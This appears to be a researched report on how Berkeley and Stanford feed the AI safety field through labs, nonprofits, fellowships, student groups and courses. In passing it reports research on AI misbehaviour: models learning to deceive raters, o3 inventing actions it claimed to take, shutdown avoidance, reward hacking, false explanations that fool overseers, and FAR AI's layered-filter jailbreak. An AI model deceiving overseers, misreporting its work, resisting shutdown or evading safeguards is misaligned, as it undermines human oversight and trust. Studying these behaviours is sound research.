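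All three had a professorship to go to. A researcher who leaves a doctorate for a lab faces a different choice, because returning to the doctorate means going back to student pay. Carroll's leave still allows for that return.

These moves let universities learn from companies. A professor who has worked at a lab knows which problems its researchers face and whom to ask about them, and can pass this on to students. But three careers are too few to show how common such moves are.

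### What people take with them

Methods are the easiest to trace because they appear in publications. At CHAI, Emmons helped show how human feedback can teach a model to deceive people who see only part of what it does. He now works on safety at DeepMind. A new employee brings knowledge of a problem, but the company decides whether to build the solution into its products, so his move doesn't mean that DeepMind uses CHAI's theory.

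Researchers often keep working together after one of them moves. In 2019 Carroll wrote a paper on cooperation between people and AI agents with Shah, then a doctoral student, and with Griffiths, Seshia, Abbeel, Dragan and others. Shah had finished at Berkeley by 2021, when he, Carroll, Dragan and others published a paper on testing such agents. Carroll and Dragan at Berkeley worked with Sadigh at Stanford, Hadfield-Menell at MIT, and Bıyık on a 2023 paper about the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback. All five had worked at CHAI.

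A wider study suggests that universities have a similar role across the field. *What holds AI safety together*, by a group of doctoral students in social science, mapped co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Universities had the most central positions in the network. Frontier labs published a lot but mostly with their own staff, and a small number of people with several affiliations held the network together. The result is provisional because the students were still asking readers to check the data. The map also omits work that labs keep secret.

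Internships let supervisors observe prospective students over time and give applicants a reference from someone well known. Carroll and Jenner both worked with CHAI before starting their doctorates. Jenner has since mentored more than a dozen people through MATS, CHAI internships and other programs.

A former student on a hiring team can also recommend people from their old group. At least three former CHAI doctoral students work on safety at DeepMind, but their publications may have mattered more than their contacts. A 2025 MATS survey that asked former fellows how the program had helped them gives some idea of how important such contacts are. The 123 responses mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from a mentor 21 times.

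Respondents to the MATS survey mentioned skills more often than their résumé, connections or references individually. MATS's conclusion that connections and credentials mattered more than skills therefore holds only if those three are counted together. The survey also doesn't represent the average fellow well, because people who stayed involved or did well were more likely to reply. A doctorate probably offers the same benefits in different proportions, because a student has five or six years to learn and publish.

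### Other ways into the field

Ten former CHAI doctoral students, counting Carroll, are known to work for safety nonprofits or on labs' safety teams. They make up about 1% of the field, which *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates had the equivalent of 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on other safety work such as policy. Their share of senior posts is larger, since Gleave and Hendrycks run organizations.

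Briefly's *New ranking* reports a chart of where OpenAI's employees studied, compiled from online professional profiles. Stanford came first by a wide margin, followed by Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. The chart covers all employees, not just those working on safety, so it is weak evidence about safety teams. It suggests, though, that Stanford is at least as important a source of OpenAI's staff as Berkeley, even though Berkeley has the better-known safety center.

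Oxford has also trained safety researchers. Benton earned a doctorate in statistics there and had also worked at Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit, before joining Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Michael Cohen completed his doctorate at Oxford and became a postdoc with Russell at CHAI, where he studies the conditions under which advanced AI agents might escape human control. Evans earned a doctorate at MIT and worked on alignment at Oxford before founding Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and is also affiliated with CHAI. Counting researchers by current workplace would therefore place Evans and Cohen in Berkeley, although neither earned a doctorate there.

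CHAI trains researchers, but it also brings in many who trained elsewhere. Five of the seven research fellows on its page have doctorates from other universities: Stanford, Oxford, Brown, Maryland and Witwatersrand in South Africa. Gleave came to Berkeley after a master's degree at Cambridge.

*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* covers a related group, people connected with effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (which gives great weight to future generations). When respondents said what had influenced them, student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of the credit given to groups of any kind, including city groups. Berkeley was not among the four. But the survey covers many causes besides AI, and it measures the influence of student societies, not of doctoral training.

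Short fellowships can take far more people than a doctoral program. MATS made about 120 offers from about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, while CHAI reported four completed doctorates in the year to April 2023. But fellows get much less training than doctoral students, and MATS looks for people who already have some. Research skills made up half the score in its main formula for experimental work. Universities teach many of those skills, so for some people the two routes aren't really alternatives.

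MATS also has trouble measuring where its fellows go. Its 2025 survey lists 94% of the 18 respondents from the most recent cohort as working at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier labs. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone has two jobs or the categories overlap almost completely. Some fellows move away from safety. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* counted three former fellows who were working on making AI systems more capable, and quoted another who had a postdoc on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time.

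### Would they have entered the field anyway?

A list of jobs can't show what CHAI changed, because some students arrived already committed to safety. In 2016 Filan studied when an AI system would rewrite its own goals. Jenner had studied reward learning with CHAI before the doctorate and had fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to the institute's *Erik Jenner*. Gleave also had an Open Philanthropy fellowship, according to Foresight Institute. Students with that much interest and support would probably have found another way into the field if Berkeley had turned them down.

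Shah's case is better evidence for CHAI's influence. He began his doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis, in which computers write programs from a description of what they should do. He joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that safe, aligned AI was important. CHAI may not have persuaded him, but it let him change subject without starting another doctorate. Without a group at Berkeley willing to take him, he might have finished the original project or left.

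Dennis also changed fields, as he worked in theoretical computer science before joining CHAI. Carroll could have encountered the center's ideas as a Berkeley undergraduate, but it is unclear from his biography whether he became interested in safety before the internship or because of it. The same is unclear for Steven Wang, a former CHAI research engineer and Berkeley undergraduate, who credits a career guide from the advice organization 80,000 Hours with getting him interested in AI safety.

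Even people who would have entered the field anyway may have become better at the work. Hadfield-Menell wrote the papers on assistance games and the off switch with three professors who knew the mathematics, and he now has a research group at MIT. But good students elsewhere also had good advisers. The effect of a Berkeley doctorate is the difference between what these people did and what they would have done at, say, Oxford or MIT, and we can't learn the latter from a list of alumni.

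## Which safety organizations have former students and faculty founded?

Former students and faculty of the two universities have founded at least six nonprofits that work on AI safety, and a seventh, METR, grew out of one of them. All seven operate from Berkeley or San Francisco. Their ties to the universities vary a lot. For example, MATS began as a Stanford program, while Paul Christiano left Berkeley years before he started the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and worked at OpenAI in between.

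| Organization | Started | Base | Founder's tie | What came from the university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | 2017 | Berkeley | Andrew Critch, Berkeley PhD and CHAI researcher | The groups it serves |
| ARC | 2021 | Berkeley | Paul Christiano, Berkeley PhD | The founder's training |
| MATS | 2021 | Berkeley | Organizers at Stanford's SERI | The program itself |
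| CAIS | 2022 | San Francisco | Dan Hendrycks, Berkeley PhD | People and a line of research |
| FAR AI | 2022 | Berkeley | Adam Gleave, Berkeley PhD | People and a line of research |
| METR | 2023 | Berkeley | None directly; it was part of ARC | Some of its staff |
| Transluce | 2024 | San Francisco | Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley professor | A line of research |

### CAIS and FAR AI

Hendrycks and Gleave both started their organizations around the end of their doctorates. Hendrycks founded CAIS with Oliver Zhang, who had co-founded MATS at Stanford and left it for the new nonprofit. CAIS has ties to both universities but was never a project of either. Its early funding included $6.5 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose bankruptcy administrators later investigated the payments.

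CAIS does research, gives other researchers computing power and campaigns publicly. It organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk and backed SB 1047. Hendrycks helped build widely used tests of language models as a student, and CAIS still makes such tests. In October 2025 it published the Remote Labor Index with the data company Scale AI. The test consists of 240 freelance projects of a kind that clients had paid people to do, such as design and architecture work. The best AI agent at the time did acceptable work on 2.5% of them.

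Gleave's *AI in 2025* dates FAR AI to 2022, a year before Gleave finished at Berkeley. At CHAI, Gleave had shown that a program can make a game-playing opponent fail by acting in seemingly random ways (Center for Human-Compatible AI). FAR AI looks for similar weaknesses in language models. In 2025 its researchers attacked a model protected by two filters, one checking what users ask and the other what the model answers. They defeated the layers one at a time and got harmful answers to 71% of their test requests.

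The organization has grown well beyond a professor's group, with separate heads of operations, finance and programs. It also brought about 25 researchers together in San Francisco on February 13, 2026, to work on detecting and preventing deception by AI systems, according to *FAR.AI Staff*.

### ARC and METR

Christiano finished a Berkeley doctorate in theoretical computer science in 2017, led work on language-model alignment at OpenAI, and founded ARC in 2021. He left ARC in 2024 for a government post. ARC is a small theory group that looks for mathematical ways to explain what a neural network does. In February 2025 it published a conjecture about circuits, which are simple models of computer programs. The conjecture holds that if a circuit has a property that would be extremely unlikely in a random circuit, there must be a short explanation for it that a program could check quickly. If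 something similar holds for neural networks, their surprising regularities should have explanations that people can find and verify.

ARC also had a team under Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, that tested whether advanced models could do dangerous things, such as copy themselves to other servers and obtain more computing power. In a METR job advertisement, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, the team took credit for persuading people in the field that such tests are necessary.

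The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and became a separate nonprofit called METR on December 4 (METR). In a trial published in July 2025, METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. Lawrence Chan from CHAI works at METR, but most of the experience behind the organization came from OpenAI.

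### Transluce

Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT, launched Transluce in October 2024. Built In's *Transluce* lists 20 employees. The lab trains AI systems to examine other AI systems, because the records of what a model does are too long for people to read. This work continues research that Steinhardt's Berkeley group began on extracting information from a model's activations.

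Transluce's best-known tool, Docent, searches records of what AI agents did. Transluce says more than 25 organizations had used it by about the end of 2025, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR. In 2025 the lab also tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found that the model often made up actions it had supposedly taken for the user.

Transluce wanted to raise $11 million for the year, and about a fifth of its funding came from paid work. It hopes to turn that work into a lasting business while donors pay for research in the public interest.

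### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

BERI helps university groups with things that are slow or difficult to arrange through a university. It hires staff, pays for equipment and events, and handles grants for projects that are not separate legal entities. Critch, who has a Berkeley doctorate in mathematics, started it in 2017 and has remained a part-time researcher at CHAI since then.

For example, BERI employs Russell's assistant, who handles travel, events and public relations, and supports his advocacy as well as his research. A university department might pay for a professor's assistant, but would be less likely to pay for publicity about the dangers of AI.

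BERI was also the fiscal sponsor of MATS until 2024, meaning that it accepted donations and handled legal matters for the program. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists $1.5 million from BERI in the first half of 2024, some of which was probably money BERI had been holding for the program. Another $450,000 followed in March 2025.

### How MATS left Stanford

MATS originally stood for "ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars." In December 2021, SERI reported that it had run a six-week trial of the program, which was meant to get more people working on alignment theory. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was the only mentor. Each participant wrote a clearer, longer version of an existing piece of research, usually a blog post.

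Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS, took part in the pilot and described it in February 2026 on *Into AI Safety*, a podcast by Jacob Haimes. All five participants were chosen from an online course run by an effective altruism group in Cambridge, England. Kidd came from a physics doctorate in Australia. So even when MATS belonged to a Stanford program, it was not mainly a way for Stanford students to enter the field.

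The program moved to Berkeley in the summer of 2022. In April that year, SERI invited applications for a second round with three stages:

1. Four weeks of reading and discussion online, at about ten hours a week.
2. A two-week trial project with a mentor.
3. Eight weeks of research in Berkeley, from July 25 to September 16, for those whose trial went well.

Participants who completed the whole program would receive $22,000, housing, and office space. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, thirty-one fellows and seven mentors took part in this first full-scale cohort.

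The organizers explained in the announcement that they believed many people had the talent for alignment research but lacked mentors, colleagues or enough money to take the risk. They argued that fellows who shared housing and offices would develop more ideas, and they had seen promising results from this arrangement with the first group. They also wanted fellows to meet alignment researchers in the Bay Area. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* gives the same reason for a grant of just over $1 million toward the second cohort, and specifically mentions Berkeley's alignment researchers.

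Kidd still thinks location matters, and compares moving to the Bay Area with moving to Los Angeles to become an actor. Speaking to all 300 people in an online program would give him 300 meetings, while bringing the same people to the Bay Area, where each could meet 1,000 others, would produce 300,000. But he recalls that very few of the many people who came in the summer of 2022 got jobs.

The legal separation took longer. Open Philanthropy, the program's main funder, had already paid its first grants for MATS, $195,000 in all, to BERI, a Berkeley nonprofit (Open Philanthropy). In June 2023, Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023) still described MATS as SERI's program. By December 1 the organizers were calling it "MATS, formerly SERI MATS" (MATS). It became an independent charity in 2024, and Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* records $3.4 million paid directly to the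 new charity.

These documents explain the move to Berkeley better than the break with Stanford. The program probably left Stanford because little still connected them. Zhang had gone to CAIS, and the other original organizer, Victor Warlop, stayed for only one more round. Kidd and Christian Smith then took over, with offices in Berkeley and money from BERI. SERI also covers subjects other than AI, so a growing program on AI alone may have become an increasingly poor fit.

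### How many people has MATS trained?

By early 2026 MATS had trained 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors (MATS). The number of fellows was above 500 when it advertised its autumn 2026 cohort (MATS). That cohort was its first in autumn, as the program moved from two cohorts a year to three (MATS). The program now also covers governance, computer security and biological risks, and has a track for people who want to start organizations.

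Of the 461 people who applied to MATS for summer 2023, 69 entered the training stage and 60 went on to do research with 15 mentors. One mentor rejected every applicant. Only 23% of the fellows had or were working toward a PhD, while 37% had no more than a bachelor's degree. Without MATS, most would probably have worked at a technology company, studied alone or done research on their own. All 17 who answered an optional question thought they would have spent the summer less usefully without the program, but people who had enjoyed it may have been more likely to answer.

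MATS reports that 80% of fellows who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security. Its later figure for everyone who finished before 2026 is 75% (MATS). The drop may not mean much, because the figures cover different groups and MATS described the work slightly differently each time.

About a tenth of the fellows who finished before 2025 have co-founded AI safety startups, some of them nonprofits. These startups include Apollo Research, a London organization that tests models for deception, and the company Theorem. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has said it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." Stanford contributed indirectly to Apollo, because SERI started the program Hobbhahn attended, but Apollo didn't come out of Stanford research.

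### Companies with a university tie

Some founders have started businesses. Critch spends most of his time as chief executive of Encultured AI, a company that first planned to test AI systems in a video game and later turned to health care. The company is linked to CHAI through Critch and did not grow out of a CHAI project.

Sydney Katz and Robert Moss founded Valgo after working in Kochenderfer's group at Stanford. They wrote a textbook with him, *Algorithms for Validation*, about testing systems where a failure could be dangerous. Valgo applies what they studied at Stanford by selling safety monitoring for such systems.

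### Why work outside the university?

Pay is one reason. Transluce advertised for researchers at $250,000 to $500,000 a year, while a postdoc at the University of California usually earns less than $100,000. Even with a large enough grant, a professor can't easily pay one member of a group several times as much as the others. Transluce needs people who could work at frontier labs, and says it often succeeds in recruiting them.

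The founders also wanted to expand existing research, which would get about 60% of the budget, or $6.6 million if the lab reached its target. That includes hiring more engineers, setting up a team to run the lab's computer systems, and spending ten times as much on computing. An engineer can spend years making a tool such as Docent reliable for other people, which would be a poor use of a doctoral student's time.

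Computing power matters even for beginners. MATS gives each fellow in its six-month extension $7,680 a month for living costs and housing and $8,000 a month for computing. A university group with ten students would need nearly $1 million a year to give each student the same computing budget.

Independent organizations can also move faster. A team testing a model before its release has to finish by the company's launch date, while a student's project can take a year or more. FAR AI advertises that it works at the pace of a startup.

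Universities also give little credit for some kinds of work. Colleagues judging a professor for tenure look mainly at publications, so running a mentoring program, maintaining software or writing standards for other testers may not help much. Kidd had a more personal reason for changing jobs. He found that research involved less work with people than he wanted.

When Transluce opened, Steinhardt and Schwettmann gave a different reason for independence. They argued that companies should not be the main judges of their own models' safety because they have a commercial interest in the result. This is a good reason not to do the work at OpenAI or Anthropic, but Steinhardt's Berkeley group was already independent of them. The plans for engineers and computing better explain why he also needed a separate lab.

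### What did they give up?

The founders gave up less academic security than one might expect. Steinhardt still leads his group at Berkeley, and Critch still works part-time at CHAI. Hendrycks and Gleave were finishing doctorates, so they gave up the chance of an academic career rather than a tenured post. The founders' employees have no prospect of tenure, so a researcher who publicly criticizes a major donor has much less protection than a professor.

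None of these organizations can award a doctorate, and a short fellowship does not fully replace one. MATS expects mentors to spend at least an hour a week with each fellow during its main program, which lasted about ten weeks in autumn 2026. It also provides research managers to help fellows plan their projects. Fellows can still miss the broad education that doctoral students get from courses. In 2023, about a quarter attended none of the four general discussion sessions, often because their mentors had set other reading. On average, fellows rated their understanding of the main approaches to alignment 1.75 points higher on a ten-point scale at the end of the program. Two rated it lower, and another former fellow said the program had led them to concentrate on a few subjects.

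Researchers outside universities can still get peer review, since anyone can submit a paper to a conference. MATS counts more than 215 publications by its fellows over four years. But a nonprofit can also publish a report on its own website without peer review, and its staff don't need reviewers' approval to keep their jobs. Transluce tries to make up for this by releasing its tools so that outsiders can check them. Kidd says people in the shared offices of Berkeley, San Francisco and London learn things that nobody publishes, partly because some honest opinions about AI safety would look bad in public.

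Donors may also have more influence. Kidd told Haimes that he had studied how Open Philanthropy chose what to fund, then formed a committee of the kind of experts it consulted and had them select MATS's mentors. Haimes saw this as a possible warning sign. Kidd replied that MATS had not consulted Open Philanthropy about mentors for at least two and a half years, and that other donors had been pickier about research topics. In 2023, though, the organizers acknowledged that funders' preferences partly shaped the choice of mentors, and said they wanted more varied funding.

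They have since raised far more money, but mostly from the same source. The cash gifts MATS lists for 2025 total $20.9 million, up from $6.2 million for 2024. About 96% of the 2025 money came from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors. CHAI has also relied heavily on these funders, so leaving a university didn't create this dependence, although Russell would still have his university salary if the grants stopped.

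## What do student groups and courses add?

Student groups at both universities introduce students to AI safety before they have chosen a career, and give some of them a first research project. Courses for credit also reach students who would never join a club. It is hard to tell how many careers the groups and courses have changed, because many students who sign up are already interested.

### Berkeley's student group

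The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) started a reading group in fall 2022. Its members also run a research program and teach a DeCal, a for-credit course that Berkeley students design and teach. Open Philanthropy recommended $227,000 for UC Berkeley to support the group, according to Good Ventures.

The research program began in spring 2023, when 12 researchers from places such as CHAI, FAR AI and Anthropic supervised 38 participants. The program accepted half of the 34 Berkeley applicants and about a third of the 62 from elsewhere. Russell was the group's faculty adviser, which allowed Berkeley participants to earn research credit. Those who knew little about AI safety also had to take the DeCal.

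One project tested whether language models would try to avoid shutdown in written scenarios, a small practical counterpart to CHAI's off-switch theory. Its supervisor, Leon Lang, later co-wrote the paper on AI systems that learn to deceive the people rating them. The program had no budget in its first semester, and a single organizer did most of the work. BASIS borrowed much of the program's design from Stanford's student group.

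By fall 2024 the group was planning five projects, most requiring at least 8 to 10 hours a week. BASIS's *Fall 2024 Projects* (2024) explains that the organizers screen applications and send each student's application to at most two mentors, who then choose whom to work with.

BASIS also has a policy fellowship, with a syllabus adapted from one at Harvard. The draft syllabus starts with the difference between AI safety and AI security. In week 1, fellows spend just under an hour watching part of a video on neural networks and reading about why AI has improved so quickly. Week 2 covers the dangers of AI, with extracts from an overview of catastrophic risks that Hendrycks co-wrote and a paper on harms from AI agents.

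In early 2026 the group held a national policy hackathon. Participants had from January 23 to February 1 to write a policy brief on deepfakes in elections, the effects of data centers on local communities, or export controls (BASIS, 2026). A student could write about any of these without believing that AI might escape human control. The organizers invited the finalists to Berkeley a month later.

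### Stanford AI Alignment

Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) split off from the university's effective altruism club in 2022. The club's organizers had noticed that talks on AI attracted students they had never met, some of whom didn't want to join the club. Some members, meanwhile, felt that the club had room for nothing but AI. Gabriel Mukobi, a student who helped set up the new group, planned to recruit in four stages. As Mukobi, in *The Tree of Life*, describes them, the organizers would:

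1. invite a wide range of students to an introductory session with free food and books;
2. put those who wanted to learn more into reading groups;
3. give the most promising of those who finished regular one-to-one meetings, shared working sessions and help finding a job;
4. stay in touch with them afterwards, so that they could advise later members.

Mukobi estimated that one organizer working ten hours a week could support 16 people in reading groups and five advanced members. At that rate, four organizers could support 64 people in reading groups and 20 advanced members. In June 2023 he called the first academic year quite successful but said the group had departed significantly from some of these plans.

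By the following month, 100 students had completed SAIA's introductory and intermediate discussions, according to a Washington Post article that the Anchorage Daily News republished. A student-led seminar counted for course credit. Luby and Edwards had launched SERI with more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, and SERI sponsored a student safety group, presumably SAIA. Open Philanthropy also had a fellowship for student organizers at many universities. It paid undergraduates up to $80,000 a year, with $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for their group's expenses.

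These are large sums for student clubs. Stanford's HAI gives each of its student groups up to $1,000 a year for things like lunches and visiting speakers. Each group needs a faculty mentor and members from at least two disciplines, according to Stanford HAI's *Student Affinity Groups*. One of the 2025–26 groups studied global AI governance. Another, on how technology affects people's judgment, recruited more than 20 students and presented its research at three conferences or events in 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Student Affinity Groups Take On Society's Emerging Questions*.

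### An introductory course, week by week

In 2023 Edwards said a postdoc would soon teach alignment in Stanford's computer science department, as a regular class rather than one led by students. Max Lamparth, a postdoc at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, CISAC and SERI, created CS 120, Introduction to AI Safety. Barrett, Luby and Edwards advised him on his teaching, according to Stanford's *Max Lamparth*. This is the schedule for autumn 2025 from Stanford (2025):

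| Week | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What "safe AI" means | Machine learning recap (optional) |
| 2 | Reward functions, alignment and human preferences | Building human preferences into AI |
| 3 | Checking that AI systems work as intended (Sydney Katz, Stanford) | How training data affects a model |
| 4 | Safety needs today, "beyond the hype" | Combining many people's preferences into one choice (Martin Castillo-Quintana, Chicago) |
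| 5 | AI and mental health (Declan Grabb and Andrea Vallone, OpenAI) | Attacking models to find their weaknesses; systems with several agents |
| 6 | Interpretability | Formal methods; safe interaction with people |
| 7 | What intelligence is, and whether it wants anything (optional) | Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards (Nicholas Carlini, Anthropic) |
| 8 | Evaluating AI systems; AI governance | Toward a science of model behavior (Daniel Johnson, Transluce) |
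| 9 | Supervising advanced AI | Guest session (Deb Raji, Berkeley) |
| 10 | No class | No class |
| 11 | Help with projects (optional) | Help with projects (optional) |

A newcomer starts with CHAI's basic problem of how to turn what people want into something a machine can pursue. Weeks 3 and 6 include the testing and verification that Stanford's safety center is known for. The lecture on supervising advanced AI comes closest to covering loss of control. If an AI system writes a million lines of code, for example, no supervisor can read them all, so people need another way to check whether the code does what they asked.

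Students take weekly quizzes. A final project counts for a third of the grade, and reviews of two other projects count for a twelfth. The project can be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations, so the course also suits people who don't program.

The course has changed quickly. Most of the guests in Stanford (2024), including Katz and Robert Moss, had Stanford ties, while five of the six guest sessions in 2025 had speakers from elsewhere. The mental-health session was also new in 2025. But the course may not continue, because it depended on Lamparth, whose postdoc has ended. In November 2026, its web page still showed the 2025 schedule.

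### Other courses

SERI's *Courses* also lists Edwards and Luby's Preventing Human Extinction (four units) and Lamparth's Introduction to AI Governance (three or four units). Edwards and Luby cover other threats as well as AI, so their students can compare the risks.

More advanced courses differ in what they treat as the main problem. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* is for graduate students who want to know whether an AI much smarter than people would do what its operator intended. The reading includes Berkeley's papers on assistance games and the off switch, so at least one Stanford course covers CHAI's theory. The course leaves out criminal misuse, bias and conflicts between different people's preferences. Udell's *Constrained and Safe AI* teaches doctoral students methods for enforcing hard limits on AI systems, with applications in robotics, finance and health care. In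 their spring 2026 course *How to make a moral agent*, Moore and Gottlieb (2026) ask who is to blame when ChatGPT tells a lie.

A law professor, a political scientist and two computer scientists teach a course on AI governance. For the first class in autumn 2025, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) assigned *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which takes the opposite view. Students outside the law school write a philosophy paper and a policy memo, and design a test for one capability of an AI model, such as deception. Each of the three counts for 30% of the grade.

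Many more students learn some of the underlying mathematics in Kochenderfer's Decision Making Under Uncertainty, though most of them probably don't think of it as a course on AI safety. The course teaches how to choose actions with incomplete information, which an aircraft's collision-avoidance system has to do. It had the second-highest enrollment of any Stanford course in autumn 2025, with 50 more students than a year earlier (Argento, 2025, *COLLEGE and computer science among most enrolled 2025 fall course*).

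### Berkeley's faculty-run series

Will Fithian, a statistician, and Wes Holliday, a philosopher and logician, organize Berkeley AI Risk, which has a speaker series and a reading group. They ask, for instance, how people can avoid gradually losing power as AI systems take over more roles in society, and whether humanity could decide not to build autonomous, generally intelligent AI, as it has decided not to clone people. Berkeley AI Risk lists 43 campus units, including music and ancient Greek, with scholars who are concerned about such risks. Some of the units overlap, and a department may be listed because of a single professor.

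Fithian's graduate reading group in spring 2026 spent 15 weeks on interpretability. The schedule in Fithian (2026), in *AI Interpretability*, has three parts:

- Weeks 1–4 ask what interpretability is for. They include essays by the researcher Neel Nanda that question the field's most ambitious goals.
- Weeks 5–13 cover methods, such as changing a model's activations to see how its behavior changes. Week 9 is on the Berkeley paper by Burns and colleagues about finding true answers inside a model.
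- Weeks 14–15 cover limits, including how AI systems could write false explanations of a model to fool the people overseeing it.

This is much more specialized than CS 120, and participants have to read the research papers themselves.

### Do the groups change careers?

Mukobi wanted to judge SAIA mainly by the number of students who moved into alignment work because of it. That is the right measure, but it is much harder to get than a count of members or papers. MIT AI Alignment reports more than 300 active members and 43 papers by members and alumni. The papers show that students there are doing research, but some of those students might have done it without a club.

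Evidence from individual careers has the same weakness, because people who organize a safety group or apply to do alignment research are already interested in the subject. Aditya Mehta helped build the BASIS community and then became a research fellow at an AI safety program, according to ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* (2026). Simon Lermen co-wrote the shutdown study from the 2023 research program, and two years later was first author of the paper on false explanations that Fithian's group read.

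Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, in which Stanford's student groups did well, took place two years before BASIS and SAIA began. It also covered only people who had become involved, not those who had lost interest.

Suppose 100 students finish a reading group and ten of them later work in AI safety. If eight had already planned to, the group changed two careers, but a follow-up of its members would still find ten. A better study would also follow rejected applicants, such as the 58 BASIS's mentors turned down in 2023. Even that comparison would favor the program, because successful applicants generally had more research experience. Choosing randomly among equally good applicants would give a much clearer answer.

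A small effect might still be worth funding. Mukobi argued that a few additional people a year would justify the cost, since their work could be worth millions of dollars. This depends on how much the donor values alignment research and whether those people go on to do it. Some students could instead use what they learn to make AI more capable, so Mukobi wanted to select students for altruism and concern about safety.

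It is also uncertain whether student organizers go on to do the research they recruit others for. Mukobi, posting as GabeM, mentioned a claim that many do after graduating and asked if anyone had even anecdotal evidence of it.

The plan also assumed that students had years to prepare. At a Stanford event in November 2026, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon told about 200 people that technically minded students had one year left to contribute at frontier labs. After that, he expected AI to improve itself and the remaining work to be political (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). If Coxon is right, a first-year student who joins a reading group today will finish too late for technical work, and the policy programs will matter more.

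### Do they recruit for one worldview?

In the same 2023 Washington Post article, critics said the AI safety movement was unscientific and concentrated on one kind of catastrophe. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, said it drew attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at Princeton, attributed the movement's influence to social structures built around exchanging ideas. Edwards, who helps run SERI, was also uneasy, saying that students relied on online forums where readers' comments took the place of expert review.

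SAIA's early plans support part of this criticism. Mukobi wrote that the group would avoid targeted outreach to "unaligned AI professors", the people most likely to challenge its assumptions. An email advertising the seminar to students didn't mention effective altruism, although the group had come out of that movement. Mukobi separated the two because people could work on alignment without sharing the movement's outlook. When told that some people found the movement cultish, he said he understood the concern.

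Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that racist algorithms and rogue AI both result from systems not behaving as their programmers intended. He said the foundation concentrated on the more speculative risks because others were neglecting them. This doesn't show whether students feel free to disagree with a donor that may be paying them $80,000 a year.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student publication *Stanford Review*, accuses effective altruists of planning a campaign to slow AI development. Wang's evidence includes shared donors, past jobs and forum accounts at national organizations. These show that the people involved are connected, but not that they planned the campaign together.

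Students also have more alternatives than they did in 2022. Stanford Critical AI launched in March 2026 with a grant from the university's McCoy Family Center for Ethics. It brings students and faculty together to study how AI changes power, ethics and governance.

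## How closely are these groups tied to industry and mainstream machine learning?

Berkeley and Stanford researchers have given the AI industry a list of safety problems, a standard test of language models and a widely used training method. Professors also hold positions at companies and found their own, and companies fund programs on both campuses. The groups are tied to industry closely enough that some of the same people work on both safety and making AI more capable.

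### Safety as ordinary machine learning

In June 2016, two months before CHAI opened, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five problems that machine learning researchers could start working on immediately. Of its six authors, Steinhardt was at Stanford, Christiano was at Berkeley, three worked at Google and one worked at OpenAI. Two of the Google researchers, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic.

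Much of the public debate at the time was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought that such extreme scenarios led to speculation and that nobody needed them to discuss accidents productively. They used a robot that cleans offices as their example:

| Problem | What the robot might do | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster | Wrong objective |
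| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess | Wrong objective |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone | Right objective, but too expensive to check often |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Learning by trial and error |
| Distributional shift | Use office methods on a factory floor | Conditions that differ from training |

The paper also explains why simple solutions fail. Designers could penalize the robot for any change to its surroundings, but then it would try to stop people from changing things. They could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. That works badly if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing means dropping it. The paper mentions CHAI's assistance games as another possible solution, but they are still far from practical use.

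All five problems are still open, and reward hacking has become common in leading language models. Google DeepMind researches oversight in which two AI systems debate so that a weaker judge can supervise them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases and argues that the original framework misses important parts of them.

The paper itself helped safety more than capability, because it gave mainstream researchers problems they could work on without accepting any view about superintelligence. The benefits of later work were more mixed. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs on people's comparisons of short video clips, which led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use RLHF to make chatbots safer, but it also made them much more useful and easier to sell.

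### MMLU

MMLU came from a group that included Hendrycks, Song and Steinhardt at Berkeley. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for medical licensing exams. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

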